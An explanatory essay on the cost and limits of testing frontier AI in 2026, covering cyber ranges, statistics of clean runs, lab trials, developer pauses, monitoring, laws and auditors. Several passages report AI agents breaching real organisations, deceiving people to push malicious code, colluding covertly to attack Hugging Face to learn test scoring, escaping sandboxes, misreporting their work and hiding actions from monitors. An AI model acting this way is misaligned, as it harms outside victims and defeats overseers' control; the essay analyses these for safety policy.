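AISI tested the models without their developers' safeguards against misuse, to find out the most they could do. The range was also easier to attack than a real target because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately built-in attack route. The test is dynamic in that the model acts over many hours, but the network hardly reacts. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

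AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models solved the range in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. That is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate below 78 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 12 times out of 12.

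Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but still no human or AI defenders. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits. The builders had switched off one standard Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation, and an error in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. These faults make the range easier to attack than a well-run company's network. However, AISI thinks that better supporting software, larger budgets or human guidance could have improved the models' results.

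### What the tests cost

| Item | Published cost or time |
|---|---|
| One attempt at a shorter cyber task, up to 50 million tokens | About $10 on average, under $60 at most |
| One 100-million-token run on The Last Ones | $85 (Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6), $46 (GLM-5.2), $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| Median Zero Energy run, GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 and 15.4 hours |
| Median Zero Energy run, GPT-6 Astra | $429 and 42.6 hours |
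| Designing, building and securing Zero Energy | Five months |

The figures for shorter tasks come from AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, and those for The Last Ones come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Help Net Security reports the cost of the Zero Energy runs, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports how long that range took to build.

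Computing is a small part of the cost of a test with ten or twelve runs. Twelve runs at $168 each cost about $2,000. If five people spent the five months building the Zero Energy range, at an assumed salary of $150,000 a year each, their time cost over $300,000. AISI can spread that cost over every model it tests, but only while the range separates strong models from weaker ones. Two models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it.

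Computing costs more when testers want to know the limit of what a model can do. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate:

s ≈ a + b · log₂(T)

Here s is the success rate, T is the number of tokens allowed, and a and b are constants for a given model and set of tasks. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. The token limit doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. Another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. At the price per token of an Opus run on The Last Ones, one attempt would then cost about $1,060.

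A tester who stops early may call a model harmless when it only ran out of tokens. When AISI raised the limit in its tests from 10 million to 50 million tokens, models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks for the first time. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained more from large token budgets, so a fixed budget understates progress more with each generation. They recommend reporting a curve of performance against budget instead of a single score.

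### Tasks that are too short

Evaluators also compare models by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a reliability of 80 per cent. At that level, AISI estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on cyber tasks at 16 minutes. METR, a research non-profit, applies the method to software tasks, and AISI calculates from METR's results that the horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024.

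Analysts can estimate a horizon by fitting a curve such as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

- p is the chance that the model completes a task.
- t is the time the task takes a human expert.
- h is the horizon at 50 per cent reliability.
- β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The fit depends on tasks that the model sometimes fails. If the model completes every task, p is close to 1 at every t in the data, and any large enough h fits about equally well.

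Both organisations have reached this point. In May 2026 METR said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only six of AISI's shorter cyber tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt, even when AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

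Longer tasks are expensive because evaluators have to time people doing them. AISI has timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. Paying three experts $100 an hour to attempt each of 20 100-hour tasks would cost $600,000 for the timings alone. If models' time horizons keep doubling every 4.2 months, tasks eight times as long as today's would stay useful for only about a year longer.

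### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Cyber tests run on computers, but one fear about biology is that a model could help an untrained person do dangerous laboratory work. Developers usually test this with questions. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says models outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions and on troubleshooting laboratory problems, but such scores don't show whether a beginner could follow the advice successfully in a laboratory.

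*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs help novices with laboratory biology. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from three companies, with some of the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. Participants received goals but no instructions and had to choose their own materials. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

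The main measure, chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with the AI models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

People with models did better on other measures. In the cell-culture task, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, more people with models than without reached the step. After seeing how few people had finished, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with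 a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Analyses chosen after seeing results deserve less weight, but these suggest a modest benefit more than no benefit.

The trial also suggests why question sets can mislead. The models often gave wrong sequences and materials in the cloning task, and beginners may not recognise such errors or know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

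The trial's weakness was its size. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to finish. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. With the expected rates, n is 72, close to the number they recruited. With the 6.6 per cent rate they observed, detecting a doubling would take about 350 people per group.

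Participants attended 37 sessions on average, so the trial used about 22,600 hours of their time. At an assumed $25 an hour, their pay would be about $570,000, not counting staff, equipment and materials. A trial with 700 people would need over 100,000 hours. AI developers can share this expense because one trial covers several companies' models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the funders and had a representative on the board that authorised publication, but the funders had no authority over the trial's design.

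The delay may matter more than the expense. The results appeared in February 2026, almost eight months after the trial began. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had released newer models, and the researchers warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst a frontier model could do. A developer would fall behind its competitors if it waited for such a trial before each release, and would learn the result too late to inform the release decision if it didn't wait.

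Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors, whose role would be much like that of peer reviewers of a tower's design, state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding when those assumptions no longer hold. They note that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They also define four levels of assurance and consider the two highest not yet feasible.

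### How many clean runs are enough

A range measures what a model can do when a tester tells it to attack. A developer also needs to know how often a model will do something harmful that nobody asked for. A few runs are not enough to estimate this if the behaviour is rare.

The arithmetic behind the reactor analysts' 59 simulations applies here too. For n independent runs without a failure, the highest failure rate p still compatible with the record at 95 per cent confidence is given by

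(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The last column below assumes $300 a run, about midway between the two median costs on Zero Energy.

| Runs without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 per cent | $3,000 |
| 100 | 3 per cent | $30,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $900,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $9 million |

At 15.4 hours each, 30,000 runs would take a month with about 640 running at once. Even that many test runs may not be enough for a popular product, because if customers started a million runs a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 failures a day.

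Shorter tasks cost less to run, which makes large samples affordable. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a security firm's account of OpenAI's and AISI's results, reports 34 serious warnings about GPT-6 Astra's conduct in 54,218 simulated tasks, or about one in 1,600. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had 73. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance if both models did the same number of tasks, and a dozen long runs could not have revealed it.

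The formula also assumes that runs are independent and resemble real use. Running the same scenario repeatedly provides less information than running new ones. Survey statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

where m is the number of runs per scenario and r measures how alike those runs are, from 0 to 1. If testers run 300 scenarios 100 times each and r is 0.1, the 30,000 runs are worth about 2,750 independent ones. A clean record would then rule out only failure rates above roughly 1 in 900, although the $9 million bill would be the same.

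Running more tests does not cover situations that the testers left out. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, by the European think tank CFG, points out that users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite thorough testing beforehand. A model that detects that it is being tested may also behave differently in real use. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

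### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026 AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models on two ranges. The models had access to the open internet so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, says that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived people in the attempt. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

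Ten in 122 is 8.2 per cent. At that rate, the chance that 20 independent runs would show nothing is

(1 − 10/122)²⁰ ≈ 0.18

A tester who stopped at 20 runs would therefore miss the problem about 18 per cent of the time, and reducing that to 5 per cent would take about 35 runs.

The single rate averages over large differences between models, however. Anthropic's Mythos 5 failed in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44 combined. At these separate rates, 20 runs would reveal no failures about 1 per cent of the time for Mythos 5 and 56 per cent of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if the 44 clean runs had all come from one model, they would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7 per cent.

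The settings differed too. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. AISI doesn't think this error explains every breach, because agents also broke the limits in some runs with correct instructions. OpenAI adds that the instructions named the systems that were in and out of scope but did not say how agents could use the internet. The runs were also not independent, because some agents found and used accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left online. The 8.2 per cent figure is therefore a poor forecast of how often any one model would break the limits in ordinary use.

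As the incident showed, testing AI models can risk harming people outside the laboratory, which crash tests rarely do. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests while several teams tightened internet access, set up live monitoring and changed how they design evaluations. It resumed most testing about two months later, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI had allowed internet access so that tests could copy the conditions of a real attack, and the tighter controls make that harder.

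## Pressures on AI developers to test more

Well before the incidents of 2026, AI companies had promised to test for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with published policies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Most policies name capability levels that would pose a severe risk, and companies compare their test results with these levels. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, also needs them during development.

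The companies wrote these rules themselves and could relax them. OpenAI could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk did not rise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The article also mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The company's head of preparedness said that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". If the reports are right, OpenAI used at least part of the time saved by automation to release models sooner.

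### The Hugging Face breach and two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026), an investigation by METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that more than half of them joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose of the attack was to find out how the test was scored.

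OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, describes the later steps. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. OpenAI also postponed its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

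The more expensive change was to monitoring. Before July, OpenAI had monitored its internal coding agents and the training runs it considered riskiest, but not every run that used tools. It then began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol models. Small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

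OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing being monitored. A company that spends $100 million a year on such computing would therefore pay about $20 million more each year, whereas most of the cost of building a test range is paid only once.

The sequence favours the explanation based on disasters over the one based on tools. OpenAI already had a working monitor and was using it on part of its research, and it extended the coverage within weeks of the breach. However, OpenAI also says it slowed down because of early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level, at which its own policy required safeguards during development. The breach and the policy both gave OpenAI reason to act in the same month.

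A second escape followed on 20 September, when a research model in training used a configuration error in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to get limited internet access and query a public chatbot. OpenAI told reporters that its monitor caught the escape, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped from their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, this time with no live internet access.

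Human specialists would probably have needed much longer than 11 days for such a search. Tools did matter here, since the abilities that made the models dangerous also made it easier to test their containment. But OpenAI could have run the exercise in the spring and did so only after an escape.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

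This is the clearest case of a test result changing a release decision. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. His remark suggests that the example is limited, because a company has a commercial reason to look for faults that hurt its customers, such as a model lying about its work, but much less reason to look for faults that harm only people who aren't its customers.

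The decision also set OpenAI back less than scrapping a whole model would have. OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning, so it lost only the last stage of the work and some time. By 1 December, AISI had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Anthropic's disclosures and its delay

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

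Anthropic took its larger step in November and denies that an incident caused it. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic will extend the delay if security has not improved enough by then, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Dozens of engineers have moved from building capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following them. Smaller-scale research continues, which will recover some of the lost time.

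Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, its researchers may use the model for safety and security work but not to improve the next generation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the wait gives people time to study the new model first.

If no incident prompted Anthropic's delay, it is evidence against the claim that developers act only after a disaster, but weak evidence, because the company had just had several incidents and had watched a rival have worse ones. Anthropic could also afford to wait. It had completed the largest stock-market flotation in history on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and announced the delay only afterwards.

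### Which changes lasted

| Change | Announced | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses in training | August and September | Over; training resumed on 1 October |
| Monitoring of OpenAI's models | August | Extended to most internal and external use |
| Training without live internet access | October | In force |
| Safety cases at OpenAI | Proposed in September | Required for research jobs in which a model acts as an agent |
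| GPT-6.1 Astra | September | Not released |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | November | Postponed to January |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | November | On trial |

The pauses were short, but the controls remained in place afterwards. Safety cases are an example of a promise becoming reported practice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Under its guidelines, developers would keep tamper-proof records of what agents do and limit how often a model may recognise that it is being tested. The guidelines do not cover deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

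Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review between research, internal use and release. OpenAI admits that these requirements slow its releases. The Insider describes how the company enforces them through a system called Control Room. Each research job has its own identity in the system, and the software that runs a model needs authorization from Control Room before it produces output. Staff or the monitor can stop a job within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, frontier research stops until the system is working again.

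Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies, and one outside check was less reassuring. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

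It is too early to say whether any of these changes will last. The US Air Force changed its practice within months of the B-47 crashes but took 11 years to make compliance mandatory, and in the meantime its suppliers kept using the methods they preferred. OpenAI has no outside obligation to keep spending 20 per cent more on monitored computing. After a year without an incident, that money would look wasted, and Petroski thinks this is how safety margins disappear.

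### What the laws require

| Measure | Testing or audit | From | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluation, including adversarial testing, of the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, which the company must follow, and published summaries of its risk assessments | January 2026 | Yes |
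| New York's RAISE Act | A published safety protocol and reports of incidents | January 2027 | Yes |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Signed September 2026 | No |

The EU's law is the only binding one in the table that directly requires a company to run its model and try to provoke bad behaviour. California's law holds a company to the tests described in its own framework, so a company can reduce its testing obligations by committing to fewer tests. The state laws mostly impose documentation duties, which an official can check without running a model.

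The laws have still changed what companies write down. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to show how its practices fit California's act and the EU's code of practice. Under the EU rules, it has committed to considering at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Six months is a long time for such a report to go without review, since GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra all appeared or failed their tests within three months.

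The accord is stricter on paper than the state laws because it includes an outside auditor. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September, and the Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police". Signatories can ignore it without breaking the law, but it has already had some effect, since OpenAI cites it as a reason for admitting outside assessors.

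Two leading developers now want the law to require more of AI companies, but they disagree about whether states should be able to add their own rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) explains that OpenAI would write the approach of California, New York and Illinois (in its bill SB 315) into federal law and then bar states from making their own rules. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in many areas. OpenAI's proposal would limit what a company could lose by skipping a test, while Amodei's would set no such limit.

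Amodei proposes five principles, all for companies at or near the frontier:

1. They would assess risks before training a new frontier model and before using it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit them, and officials could block a dangerous model.
3. Independent evaluators would have almost the same access as employees.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
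5. Officials could stop the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities.

A developer would also remain liable for harm caused by its carelessness even if it had obeyed every rule. Compliance would therefore not reduce s, the developer's share of the loss in the inequality.

Two states have taken OpenAI to court, and if they win, its expected cost of skipping a safety test will rise without any new statute. Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order against the company in September. In November California sued, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

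Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) collects some reactions to Amodei's proposals, including criticism from the industry. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei says nothing about keeping regulators honest, and that rules only the largest laboratories can afford to follow would let them shut out newcomers. The first objection is fair. The second is weaker if the rules apply only at the frontier, though a newcomer would face the full cost at once on reaching it.

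### Outside auditors

If a law or accord calls for audits, someone must be able to carry them out. Brundage and colleagues propose a profession of frontier AI auditors, who would check companies' claims about safety and security and compare their practice with relevant standards. The auditors would examine the whole company rather than one model, because harm can come from an internal system that no customer uses. Their audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction.

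Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, auditors would see the model's internals, the training process, records of decisions and how the company allocates its computing power, and they would interview staff. The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues want the first level for all frontier AI and the second, soon, for the companies closest to the state of the art.

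The company being audited usually pays the auditor, which creates an obvious conflict of interest. To address this, the proposal recommends disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and standard contracts so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor. It also calls for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees accountants, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would still depend on fees from the companies they audit, and the proposal calls for urgent study of other ways to pay them.

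There are also few auditors. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the four organisations that OpenAI chose as assessors in November. The overlap partly reflects how few people can do the work. It also means some supporters of the proposal could gain from it, as the makers of crash-tested seats stood to gain from the FAA's rule.

OpenAI's programme is still far from what was promised. In September Altman pledged to match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo will investigate whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

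Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes Apollo's terms for working inside OpenAI. Six people will spend four months there and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove information because it is confidential, but not because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

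Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it without prior approval. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

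These limits matter because an assessor who sees only what the company selects may miss the same things the company missed. But the pilot review by METR and Redwood shows that outsiders with some access can find serious faults. This is close to the kind of evidence that was missing for the peer review of tall buildings.

### What a developer can gain

West Coast tower developers paid for analysis because it got them permission to leave out an expensive frame. The nearest AI equivalent is staged release. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical cyber level. Two days later it began offering the model to a limited set of organisations, with the full cyber abilities reserved for a small group of testers. Tests and safeguards let OpenAI sell a model that it would otherwise have had to withhold under its own policy.

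A building official could refuse to approve a tower, and the developer could not rewrite the building code. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote the rule that held Astra back and judged its own compliance. Testing is therefore rewarded only as long as the company follows its own policy, unless a regulator takes over the decision, as Amodei proposes.

Amodei claims that responsible practices also help with recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few candidates do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the mechanism plausible but notes that applicants may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Amodei gives no figures, and he has an obvious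 interest in the claim being believed.

Insurers could reward testing by charging less to cover a model that had passed an audit, but that market has hardly begun. In January 2026 insurers were still asking governments whether they could exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to answer quickly either way. They also want government buyers to require audits, most strictly in health and defence. Such a buyer would have power like the Air Force's over any supplier that needed the contract, but one contract may not be enough to sway a company that has just raised $81.3 billion.

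### Testing as lost time

A developer has to weigh these gains against the risk that rivals will overtake it while it tests. Anthropic changed its policy for this reason. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped this promise in the February 2026 version and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Nine months later it delayed a model anyway, so a company can do more than it has promised. The delay was voluntary, though, so Anthropic could also choose to end it.

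Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead. Not all of his rivals slowed down with him. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formal account of why even a terrible danger may not slow such a race. The full model runs in continuous time, but a one-step version shows the central idea. Two developers are racing, and whichever deploys first may cause a catastrophe that ruins both. A developer compares two outcomes:

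deploying first: (1 − p)·A − p·D

letting the rival deploy first: (1 − p)·B − p·D

- p is the chance of catastrophe.
- A is the winner's prize and B what the loser gets.
- D is the loss each side suffers in a catastrophe.

Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and harms both developers by D, whichever of them deploys first. If there is no catastrophe, the first to deploy gains A and the other gains B. Deploying first is then worth (1 − p)·(A − B) more than letting the rival go first, and this difference doesn't depend on D. With p = 0.1, A = 100, B = 0 and D = 2,000, deploying first is worth −110 and letting the rival go first is worth −200. Both developers would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather deploy first than let the rival do so. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the difference would still be 90.

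In this model, safety testing is an "alignment tax", meaning that a developer loses time and gains nothing for itself. Tan concludes that smaller disasters (warning shots) will not stop the race, because they do not change what the winner gets.

The result depends on the catastrophe being equally likely whoever deploys. If the developer's own risk is p₁ and the rival's is p₂, the comparison again includes a term (p₂ − p₁)·D. A developer that believes it is more careful than its rival then has an even stronger reason to hurry. With risks of 5 and 10 per cent, its preference for going first rises from 90 to 195. Amodei argues similarly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that staying out of the race could leave AI in the hands of authoritarian powers.

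Events in 2026 fit the model only in part. The Hugging Face breach was a warning shot, and OpenAI did slow down, though only for weeks. But most of the damage fell on OpenAI and on identifiable victims rather than on everyone equally, so it did not cancel out as it does in the model. The assumption that the loser gets nothing also looks too strong so far, since companies a few months behind the leader still sell their AI systems. Tan describes a final race to an AI that can do all human intellectual work, and the model may fit that race better than the current market. He also cites an earlier study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which looks at developers before the race has started and finds that cooperation is stable when the danger exceeds the advantage of being first.

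Tan offers two remedies. The first is to share the prize. If winner and loser each received 50 in the example, neither would gain by going first. The second is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for 2D, the whole loss to both sides. No company could pay for a catastrophe of that size, and the courts might not survive to enforce the debt. Tan accepts this but thinks the threat would still deter companies. It would deter them less than the formula implies, because a company's owners can lose no more than the company is worth.

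Common rules would reduce the competitive disadvantage of testing by delaying every developer. OpenAI made this argument on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers prove that their safeguards work before a model passes agreed capability limits. They cited the competitive disadvantage of OpenAI's September pause, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

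OpenAI has proposed limits for superintelligence based partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Part of its appeal is that it reduces a complicated system to one number. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, and that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

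### When an AI agent decides whether to check

Developers in a hurry are also handing more of their work to AI. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems. An agent with that much responsibility may have to decide for itself whether to open an audit or run a check before proceeding. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) used a benchmark called SAFE to test how models make that choice.

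Each model plays a professional about to deploy a system in medicine, fraud detection, content moderation, cybersecurity or drug discovery. The model can deploy immediately or inspect the safety evidence first. A successful deployment earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and cancelling earns nothing. If the model inspects, the evidence shows what is wrong, and the model can then halt, proceed or fix part of the problem. Tafveez varied the chance of a problem (10, 40 or 70 per cent), its severity, the penalty for inspecting and how easy the evidence was to find. This gave 900 situations, and Tafveez ran each of four models five times on every one.

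Suppose every problem causes a failure unless the model halts. Then inspection is worth

150·p − c

where p is the chance of a problem and c the price of looking. A model that cared only about points would pay up to 15 when the chance is 10 per cent, up to 60 at 40 per cent and up to 105 at 70 per cent. Its decisions should depend heavily on p.

The table gives results for the situations in which someone offers the model a named report.

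| Model | Inspected overall | 10 per cent chance of a problem | 70 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 60% | 74% |
| o3 | 48% | 40% | 53% |

Probability affected the models' decisions to inspect much less than an expected-value calculation would suggest, although nearly all their written reasons appealed to expected value. Severity mattered far more. OpenAI's o3 inspected 15 per cent of the time when the possible harm was negligible and 89 per cent when it was high, even though the points for a failure were the same. Unless o3 assumed that minor problems seldom cause failures, it was giving weight to harm that did not affect its score.

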